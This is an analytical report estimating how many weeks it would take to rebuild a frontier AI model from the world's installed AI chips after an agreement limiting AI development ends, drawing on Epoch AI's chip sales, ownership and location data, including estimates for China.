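# Estimating how fast frontier AI could be rebuilt from the world's existing AI chips

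## The question, the units and the formula

Under an agreement that limits AI, reconstitution time is the time from the decision to rebuild a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its day) until it is ready. The question arises because an agreement can forbid making new frontier models but still let companies sell the use of existing ones. Making a model, called training, takes weeks or months of computing on specialised chips. Running the finished model for customers is called inference. Both need many chips, and largely the same ones.

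Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model of a pause between two rival countries in which serving customers and doing research draw on the same hardware, so computing used for one is unavailable for the other. Chips designed for inference are only a partial exception. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developers could likely repurpose some current inference-specialised chips for training without significant effort, but others, which have an inflexible ordering of operations, may be too poor at training to matter.

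*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an agreement of this kind. It sets a training limit, which bans training runs above a stated amount of computing, and would have member states gather their AI chips in declared data centres and monitor their use. The chips would keep running, so when such an agreement ended, the parties would still have the hardware for the training runs it had banned.

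An agreement to limit frontier AI may expire at the end of a fixed term, or a party may withdraw after giving notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers both cases and recommends four months' notice, based on construction times. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for one at gigawatt scale allows twelve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the inputs to AI, estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year. A party that returns its installed chips to training does not have to wait for construction or for new chips. If its rebuild takes a few weeks, the limit's effect ends soon after its legal force does. A rebuild that takes a year gives other governments that long to respond or negotiate again.

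A related idea in AI policy is "overhang". *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, defines it as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by scaling up training, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. The post proposes measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training computing. Reconstitution time expresses the same concern in weeks, the timescale on which a government would have to act.

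### Terms and units

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). That arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. One such operation, such as 1.5 × 2.25, is one FLOP, short for floating-point operation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does in a second, so it is a rate, like litres per second. A chip running at 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP/s for a day, which is 86,400 seconds, would do 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

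Epoch AI keeps data on more than 180 accelerators, whose speeds vary widely, so any total needs a common unit. This is usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, defines it as processing performance measured in H100s. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as 2 H100e, and a thousand older chips with a quarter of its peak speed count as 250 H100e.

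The conversion depends on the length of the numbers used, because a chip works faster on short numbers than on long ones. For its price comparisons, Epoch AI avoids choosing a length by using Total Processing Performance, which multiplies peak operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. On that measure, 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers equal 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. Epoch also warns that its sales data count chips sold rather than deployed. A chip in a warehouse, waiting for a building with enough power, is therefore in the sales figures but not in the installed stock, which is the chips at work in data centres.

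Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it does, while inference uses them unchanged. Chips do inference when a customer asks a chatbot to translate a letter, and training when the developer makes the chatbot's successor. Weights are data, so a developer can copy, store or delete them. A developer with a stored copy of a frontier model can load it without a training run. The full reconstitution time applies where the weights are gone, or where a party wants a model that the agreement never let it train.

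If a government decides on 1 March to rebuild and the model is ready on 10 May, the reconstitution time is ten weeks. Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time a party needs to get from what an agreement permits to what it forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more. For AI, breakout time can be much shorter than reconstitution time. Under the MIRI draft, which limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, a party breaks out as soon as a run exceeds that limit, when it may still be far from having a frontier model.

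### The formula

In Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues wanted to know how much computing had gone into models whose developers had not published the figure. One of their two methods counts the operations in the model's design. The other works from the hardware:

computing used = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

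Utilisation is the speed a training job achieves divided by the peak speed of its chips. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs.

Rearranging the product gives the time for a rebuild as the computing needed divided by the combined speed of the chips. The number of chips is the installed stock times the reassigned share, which is the fraction of that stock moved from its present work to the rebuild. A further term adds the time that more chips cannot shorten, such as set-up and steps that must be done in sequence.

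**T = S + D / (N × f × r × u)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | reconstitution time | weeks | to find |
| S | fixed time | weeks | 4 |
| D | computing needed | FLOP | 10²⁷ |
| N | installed stock | H100e | 10 million |
| f | reassigned share | none | 10% |
| r | peak speed of one H100e | FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ |
| u | utilisation | none | 40% |

N × r is the number of chips times the speed per chip, so its unit is FLOP/s. The fractions f and u have no units. Dividing FLOP by FLOP/s gives seconds, and dividing by 604,800 converts seconds to weeks.

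The toy values are round numbers chosen to show how the formula works. The real stock is larger, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100e of cumulative capacity. The value of r is close to the H100's actual peak on 16-bit numbers. With the toy values, the reassigned chips deliver 10⁷ × 0.1 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10²⁷ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 4.1 weeks. Adding the four fixed weeks makes T 8.1 weeks.

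The same million chips would pass the 10²⁴ threshold in 2,500 seconds, about 42 minutes. In this case, excluding fixed time, breakout in the narrow legal sense takes less than an hour, while a rebuild takes a month of computing.

The formula adds fixed time to computing time, but some preparation and testing could overlap with the run, which would make T shorter. It also assumes that all the chips start together and work equally well in a cluster of any size, which makes the estimate of T too short.

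D also needs care, because Epoch AI's training-compute estimates count only the FLOP behind the final version of a system, and developers use far more during development. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, final training runs made up a small share of research and development computing at all three. Epoch adds that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip much of the experimentation. A party repeating its own earlier work, with its notes and staff still in place, should be able to skip even more, but that is an inference and may not hold for a party that has lost its engineers.

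### When chips are scarce and when they are plentiful

Changing only the reassigned share in the toy case gives the following.

| Reassigned share | H100e in the rebuild | Computing time (weeks) | Reconstitution time (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 41.3 | 45.3 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| 10% | 1 million | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 5 million | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 10 million | 0.4 | 4.4 |

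At the top of the table, nearly all of T is computing time, so doubling the chips from 100,000 to 200,000 saves more than 20 weeks. Doubling them from 5 million to 10 million saves three days, because T is then almost all fixed time.

Computing time equals fixed time when the number of reassigned chips is D / (S × r × u), with S in seconds. Here that number is just over a million H100e. Below it, an agreement meant to lengthen reconstitution has to reduce the number of chips or increase the computing a rebuild needs. Above it, removing chips adds little time until a great many are gone.

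This split also determines which errors matter. D, N, f and u enter as a single ratio, so a factor-of-two error in any one of them matters equally, and errors can cancel or compound. In the 1% row, computing is 91% of T, so a 10% error in the number of chips changes T by about 9%. In the 50% row, computing is 17% of T, and the same error changes T by less than 2%. An analyst who believes the world is in the plentiful regime should therefore put little effort into counting chips and much more into estimating S.

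The 41-week run in the 1% row may also be slightly too long to be worthwhile. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but sees economic reasons to think runs longer than about nine months are sub-optimal. A party with so few chips would probably train a smaller model or wait for more hardware.

If the stock grows during an agreement, the case moves down the table. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Tripling N in the toy case would shorten the 1% rebuild from 45 weeks to 18, but the 50% rebuild only from 4.8 weeks to 4.3.

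### Whose rebuild

So far N has counted all the world's chips, but no single owner could redirect them all. The same formula gives different answers for a company, a state and the world as a whole, so an estimate is meaningful only if it states who would do the rebuilding.

The cases are easiest to compare if N stays the world stock and f includes each party's share. Suppose each party returns half of the stock it controls to training. For the whole world, f is 50% and the toy rebuild takes 4.8 weeks. A state with 15% of the stock, which is China's share of AI supercomputer performance in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), has an f of 7.5% and needs 9.5 weeks. A company with 5% has an f of 2.5% and needs about 20 weeks. All three cases assume four weeks of fixed time, which makes the larger parties look faster than they would be, because rival states would need time to agree before pooling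 their chips.

Deciding which chips a party controls is harder than the arithmetic suggests. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many are available remotely through cloud services. A state could claim the chips on its soil, including those that foreign firms rent, but lose access to those its own firms rent abroad.

A developer can train on chips that belong to a cloud provider. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore describes a data set of the computing power that leading developers use, separate from the one on owners. If the agreement lapses, the f of a developer that uses a cloud provider's chips depends on its contracts. A company's computing power can also grow at a different rate from the world's. OpenAI's grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, faster than the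 world stock's threefold growth in 2025.

Which party to measure depends on how the agreement ends. If one state withdraws, the relevant figure is that state's own time. If the agreement lapses for everyone, it is the shortest of the parties' separate times, because the limit loses its effect once the first party finishes. Parties rebuilding at the same time must each supply all of D from their own chips. The time calculated by pooling the world's chips is therefore a lower bound for every party, given the same world stock and the same willingness to reassign it.

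### Earlier calculations

There seems to be no published calculation of how many weeks a rebuild would take, given the world's stock of AI chips. The nearest is Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which criticizes Plan A, a US–China deal that the AI Futures Project has proposed. Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while chips kept accumulating. Forethought uses the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. With 100 times the computing power by 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, it could take a day.

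That time is derived from a stock of chips, but for a different event than a rebuild. In a rebuild, the amount of computation is known in advance, so computing time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, while fixed time stays the same. With a hundred times as many chips, the 1% toy case would take 4.4 weeks instead of 45, a tenfold gain, compared with the 25-fold gain that Forethought's rule gives.

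In Gan's model, the catch-up time also shrinks during a pause. A follower country that breaks the pause at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. This falls to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two. Computing doubles every six months in the model, so the computing for a rebuild would take a quarter as long after one year. Gan's figure drops much less because the follower has to do new research, and quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles the pace of research in the model. Gan sets initial computing to 1 instead of using a chip count, and describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

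*Compute Forecast* starts from chips and projects the world's stock in H100e, but it covers the growth of computing, not the time needed to rebuild a model. Any estimate of how many weeks a rebuild would take with the real stock is therefore a new calculation from published inputs, with no published total to check it against.

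## Counting the world's AI chips

The best public data on the installed stock, N, comes almost entirely from one research group, Epoch AI. No chip company publishes a running count of its sales, so Epoch estimates the numbers from company accounts, reported prices and executives' remarks to investors. Its method varies by company because each discloses different information. *AI Chip Sales* first covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch has since added the Chinese designer Cambricon.

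### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from AI processors and servers as "compute", separately from its revenue from cables and switches. Compute revenue came to $111.0 billion between February and October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes 95–99% of this to hardware sales and the rest to software and cloud services.

The next step is to split the revenue by chip model. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives disclose a good deal on earnings calls. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, the new Blackwell generation earned $11 billion, about a third of data-centre revenue. A quarter later it made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Most of the rest came from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

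Epoch then divides each chip model's revenue by its price. Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, so Epoch uses ranges drawn from press reports and analysts: $25,000–32,000 for a Hopper chip in 2024, $33,000–42,000 for the B200 (the first widely sold Blackwell chip), and $38,000–49,000 for its successor, the B300. Price is the weakest part of the estimate because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which bring in more money per chip, and nobody outside the company knows how many.

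Epoch AI estimated sales of 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000. Both ends of the interval are within a factor of 1.2 of the estimate. At about $43,000 per chip, 541,000 sales would bring in $23 billion of revenue.

Nvidia has provided a rare direct check on this method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million chips. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Using Huang's figures instead would add about 0.9 million H100e to the world total, or roughly 5%, which is a small error for such an indirect method.

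### Google, Amazon and the rest

Google's spending on TPUs can be estimated from the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and sells them to Google. Google's own sales can't be used because it does not sell TPUs as Nvidia sells GPUs. Broadcom reported about $20 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2025. Its executives said that custom processors made up about 65% of its AI revenue in one quarter, which implies roughly $13 billion for the year if the share held. Analysts attribute about 90% of that to Google, so Google spent around $12 billion.

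Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up what it costs to make, including the silicon, memory and packaging, and then adding Broadcom's profit. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. By this method, Google pays about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU. One research firm puts the price at $8,000, and if that were right, the same money would have bought 50% more chips.

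Amazon did not at first publish a count of its Trainium chips, so Epoch had to estimate it. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large campuses built for the AI developer Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It estimated that these were around half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a central figure of 2.5 million and a plausible range of 2–3 million.

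In February 2026 Amazon announced that "over 1.4 million" Trainium2 chips had landed. The earlier estimate was 1.8 times too high, and its range did not include the true figure. The count at the two campuses may have been roughly right (Epoch now puts it at about a million), but the guess about chips elsewhere was wrong. The error was only about 0.7 million H100e, under 4% of the world total, because each Trainium2 has two-thirds of an H100's speed. Epoch now uses Amazon's number.

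For Huawei, Epoch mostly combines other analysts' counts, which vary widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips for 2025 and the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000, though the department may have counted just the chips that China can make without foreign parts. Epoch estimates AMD's chips from revenue and prices, which is difficult because AMD reports its AI chips together with its ordinary server processors. For Cambricon, Epoch uses the unit sales in the company's annual report to derive about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, which is too few to matter for a world total.

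### Adding unlike chips together

To add these chips up, Epoch AI converts them to H100e using their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. By that measure, the seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, and the 541,000 B300s from the earlier example count as 1.37 million H100e.

For the third quarter of 2025, this gives the following amounts, with Amazon's row recalculated from its later disclosure.

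| Designer | Where the estimate starts | Million H100e sold, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue and estimated prices | 2.4 |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and estimated production cost | 0.8 |
| Amazon | Amazon's count of chips landed | 0.2 |
| AMD | Partly reported revenue and estimated prices | 0.2 |
| Huawei | Other analysts' counts | 0.1 |

Most of Epoch's 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch considers its Nvidia figures the firmest and its Trainium figures the weakest, although the disclosure has since removed much of the doubt about Trainium2. The newer Trainium3 is still missing from the estimates because, in February 2026, Epoch had too little evidence to model it.

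Those intervals apply to single chip models in single quarters. The interval for the world total could be narrower because independent errors partly cancel. For example, an overcount of Trainium might offset an undercount of TPUs. But Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, and an error in its average price would shift that whole share at once. Using a factor of 1.5 in either direction for the total as well is cautious and probably right.

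H100e measures a chip's theoretical speed. Chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, which affects how much of that speed a job can use. According to Epoch AI, the conversion is most accurate for training, the use that matters for a rebuild, because arithmetic is typically the bottleneck there.

### The total and its growth

By the end of 2025, the companies that Epoch AI tracks had sold about 20 million H100e, more than 10 million of them in 2025. This replaces the figure of more than 15 million that Epoch published when it launched the data set. Epoch last updated the data on 24 November 2026, and anyone running the formula should use the current total from the data set. The growth rate gives a good idea of what that total should be.

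Epoch AI estimated on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This supersedes the better-known January 2026 figure of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. The earlier trend line began in 2022, so it included the surge of 2023. Epoch notes that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in that surge, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over two years, quarterly sales of computing power would grow about sixfold at the new rate, compared with about elevenfold at the old one.

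Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024. Epoch sees some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but recognised no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Google's chips show why counting chips alone would miss most of this growth. Epoch's January table lists Google as receiving about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.8 million H100e. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists Broadcom's shipments at roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e. The number of chips barely changed, but their total computing power grew 2.5-fold.

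These growth rates are for sales of new chips, not the total stock. The stock tripled in 2025, from nearly 7 million H100e by Epoch's quarterly figures. It grew faster than sales because it was still catching up with their earlier surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will approach the same rate.

If each quarter of 2026 brought 2.5 times the sales of the same quarter in 2025, about 43 million H100e had been sold by the end of September 2026. Epoch reported on 18 November that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. As a rough check, applying that growth to the roughly 16 million sold by September 2025 gives about 42 million. Both calculations depend on the same sales data, so their agreement is not evidence that the underlying counts are right.

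### From chips sold to chips at work

Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, but the formula should include only chips already in use. Installation time varies, and Epoch gives no figure for it, so the delay has to be assumed.

If chips go into use one quarter after they are sold, those in use at the end of 2025 are the ones sold by the end of September. Adding up the quarterly table, with the Trainium correction, gives about 16 million H100e. If the delay is two quarters, only chips sold by the end of June count, and the total drops to about 12 million.

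| Date | Sold (million H100e) | Working, one-quarter delay | Working, two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| End of September 2026, projected | 43 | 34 | 27 |

Each quarter of delay removes roughly a fifth of the total because sales are growing so fast. If sales were flat, the newest quarter would be a small part of everything ever sold, and a delay of a few months would hardly matter.

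Which column to use also depends on how long the rebuild takes. A chip still in its box is no use to a rebuild that takes a few weeks. If the rebuild takes half a year, many boxed chips will be running before it ends, so the sold column is the better guide to the later months.

Old chips also leave the stock. Epoch does not subtract these retired chips, reasoning that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that new sales far exceed the losses. Its table supports this. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100e, so if all of them had been scrapped by the end of 2025, the stock would be only 8% smaller. (The table covers only Nvidia and Google for those years, but Epoch thinks the other makers were small.) By September 2026 the same loss would be under 4% of the projected total. Epoch's reasoning holds only while sales are growing. If an agreement stopped the production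 of new chips, retirements would matter much more, since nothing would replace the chips that failed.

The count leaves out AI chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but says its research on most of these companies was shallow. The evidence on Meta and Intel supports the low estimate. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 of its Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100, and apparently fell short. Epoch also leaves out consumer graphics cards.

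The published total is too high because it includes retired chips, and too low because it leaves out some chipmakers. Each error is less than 10%, so it seems reasonable to assume they cancel out and focus on the installation delay, which has two to four times as large an effect as either error.

### Which speed goes with an H100e

The formula's value of r is easy to get wrong by a factor of two.

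The toy value of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is close to the H100's peak on 16-bit numbers, but the chip's peak on 8-bit numbers is about twice that. Epoch counts a Cambricon chip that does 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second as 0.26 H100e, so one H100e is about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Although Epoch now defines the H100e by 8-bit speed, 2 × 10¹⁵ is the right value for the formula only if the rebuild does its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers.

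The choice of number format changes r but hardly affects the count of H100e. Halving the bits per number usually doubles peak speed on both the H100 and other chips, so the ratio between their speeds stays the same.

Some chips are exceptions. Cambricon's chip reportedly reaches 345 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which would make it 0.35 of an H100 instead of 0.26. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for its 910C, so Epoch assumes it is double the 16-bit speed. For some chips, Epoch has to use the speed on 8-bit whole numbers, which may be higher than the speed on the 8-bit fractions that training would use. These are mostly Chinese and older chips, so the problem is small for a world total but could be serious for an estimate of how fast China could rebuild.

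The toy case from the first section shows how r affects the answer. It uses 10²⁷ FLOP, a million reassigned H100e, 40% utilisation and four weeks of fixed time.

| Arithmetic in the training run | r (FLOP/s per H100e) | Reconstitution time (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| All on 16-bit numbers | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 |
| Half on 16-bit, half on 8-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.1 |
| All on 8-bit numbers | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.1 |

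The middle value is 1.3 rather than 1.5 because the 16-bit half of the work takes twice as long as the 8-bit half, so the chips spend most of their time at the slower speed.

For a rebuild by one of the leading developers, the right value is probably towards the bottom of the table, because Epoch AI understands that major AI labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training. The top row fits a developer that repeats an older 16-bit recipe or has to use chips that handle 8-bit fractions badly. Epoch AI found that in past cycles, new number formats took three to four years to reach widespread adoption. When the developer's methods are unknown, 10¹⁵ is the safer assumption for avoiding an underestimate of the rebuild time, and 2 × 10¹⁵ is safer for avoiding an overestimate.

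The whole calculation also has to use the same r. Analysts often estimate the computing used to train a model from the developer's hardware, so the published figure already depends on a value of r. Suppose a developer trained a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. That is 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the 16-bit speed and 6.9 × 10²⁶ at the 8-bit speed. A million H100e would repeat the run in ten days in either case, as long as the analyst uses the same speed to work out the time. Mixing the two speeds gives five days or twenty. Utilisation also has to be measured against the same peak, since 40% of the 16-bit peak is only 20% of the 8-bit peak.

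### A check against electricity

A count of chips implies an amount of electricity use that should be observable. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. The B300 is rated at 1,400 watts but counts as about 2.5 H100e, so it uses roughly 550 watts per H100e. The average across all chips in Epoch AI's table up to September 2025, corrected for Trainium, is about 650 watts per H100e.

That figure covers only the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the whole data centre draws roughly twice as much because of overheads in the servers, the cluster and the building. Each H100e therefore needs about 1.3 kilowatts. With a one-quarter delay, the 16 million H100e in use at the end of 2025 would need about 21 gigawatts (GW). With a two-quarter delay, the 12 million in use would need about 17 GW, which is slightly more per H100e because older chips use more power. All 20 million sold would need about 26 GW.

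In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared global AI power capacity with New York State's peak use, around 30 GW. A guide listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* made the same comparison in July, after two more quarters of growing sales, and gave the amount only as tens of gigawatts. The comparison is therefore loose, but it rules out a gross error in the chip count. A stock of 60 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have needed nearly 80 GW, and one of 5 million about 7 GW. The comparison is too loose to show whether the installation delay was one quarter or two.

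The check is also weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates its power figures for chips by multiplying its chip counts by the chips' power ratings. If the New York comparison uses the same counts, it tests little more than the arithmetic. Better evidence would start from the power figures that owners report. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into a count of about 1.7 million chips. Similar disclosures from the other large owners would give a world total that does not depend on Nvidia's prices or Broadcom's margins.

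## Who holds the chips and how many could be reassigned

An AI chip can be in one country, its owner in a second and its user in a third. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that Aolani Cloud has leased Nvidia H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, since February 2025. Aolani's holding company is in the Cayman Islands. These H100s would be listed under Aolani in a table of owners, ByteDance in a table of users and Malaysia in a table of locations.

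Users, owners and governments all matter to a rebuild. Users decide day to day what their chips work on, within the terms of their contracts. Owners decide who gets the chips when those contracts end. A government can usually give orders about chips in its territory, whoever owns them.

### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in Google's own TPUs.

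Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI infers the split from partial evidence. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half between the companies, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. For Meta, the analysts' share of about 11% would have meant that the portion of its capital spending going to Nvidia fell in 2025. That seemed unlikely during a building boom, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%.

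Other owners had far fewer chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 850,000 H100e, or 4% of the total. SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI, had about 550,000. Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The remaining sixth belonged to dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training.

Epoch's ownership shares stop at the end of 2025. Epoch assigns every TPU to Google, an assumption that is already becoming outdated because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

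### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies, so they barely appear in a table of chip owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the five AI developers with the most computing power in December 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
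| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million in operation if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% of the 12 million if they take two. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The later figures support this if installation takes one quarter, but not if it takes two.

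DeepMind's interval is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Google rents out a large portion of its computing power or uses it for other internal work, so DeepMind can't use that portion.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the working stock at the end of 2025, and their share has probably grown since. Outside forecasts put each company at 5–6 GW of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly fourfold growth in H100 equivalents over the year. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in that time, their combined share would reach about 28%.

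### Locations

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate of where the chips are, based on customs records and data on domestic production. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% in the rest of the world.

The 15% for China in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* came from a list of known large machines, on which the United States had 75%. The list misses unannounced clusters. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who also use Epoch's data on clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. Customs records don't depend on announcements, although smuggled chips may be missing or misdescribed. The newer, lower figure of 10% is better for a rebuild estimate. In the first section's toy case, where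 China reassigns half its chips, using 10% instead of 15% lengthens its rebuild from 9.5 weeks to 12.3.

### Why estimates for China differ

Published estimates of China's share run from about 5% to 15%, partly because they count different chips. The 5% figure covers chips that Chinese companies own and bought legally, including those from Chinese makers. These totaled about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 400,000 came from Nvidia through official channels and most of the rest from Huawei.

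An official Chinese figure provides a rough check on the estimated legal stock. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 EFLOPS by June 2025, where one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100e, this equals about 790,000 H100e. The research firm IDC projected 1,037 EFLOPS, or just over a million H100e, for the end of the year. The two counts may not cover the same chips, but they make a factor-of-two error in the estimate look unlikely.

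Smuggled chips add to these totals. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100e, mostly from two large cases. Epoch lowers this total because some allegations may be false, then raises it on the assumption that investigators find about a quarter of smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells, which gives about 700,000 H100e.

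Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, well inside that interval. Much of the spread comes from the detection rate, which is close to a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

More recent evidence supports a substantial total but does not narrow the range. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) examined six months of government records on diverted chips and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

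| Chips counted as China's, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| Legally acquired, including Chinese-made | 1.16 | 6% |
| With smuggled chips, low end | 1.45 | 7% |
| With smuggled chips, central estimate | 1.82 | 9% |
| With smuggled chips, high end | 2.76 | 14% |

The central estimate of the total, 9%, is close to the 10% from customs records. The two figures come from different methods and may cover different periods, so their agreement is only weak support for the estimate.

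The 1.16 million already includes Chinese-made chips, but their future supply matters for any agreement that lasts several years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100e, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei got ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese-made memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

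These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds solid evidence of such rentals and thinks that Alibaba and ByteDance have relied mainly on remote access to Nvidia chips. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* describes an arrangement in Malaysia, again through Aolani Cloud, that would give ByteDance about 36,000 B200s. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 90,000 H100e, more than Huawei has at Horinger. There seems to be no published total for these rentals.

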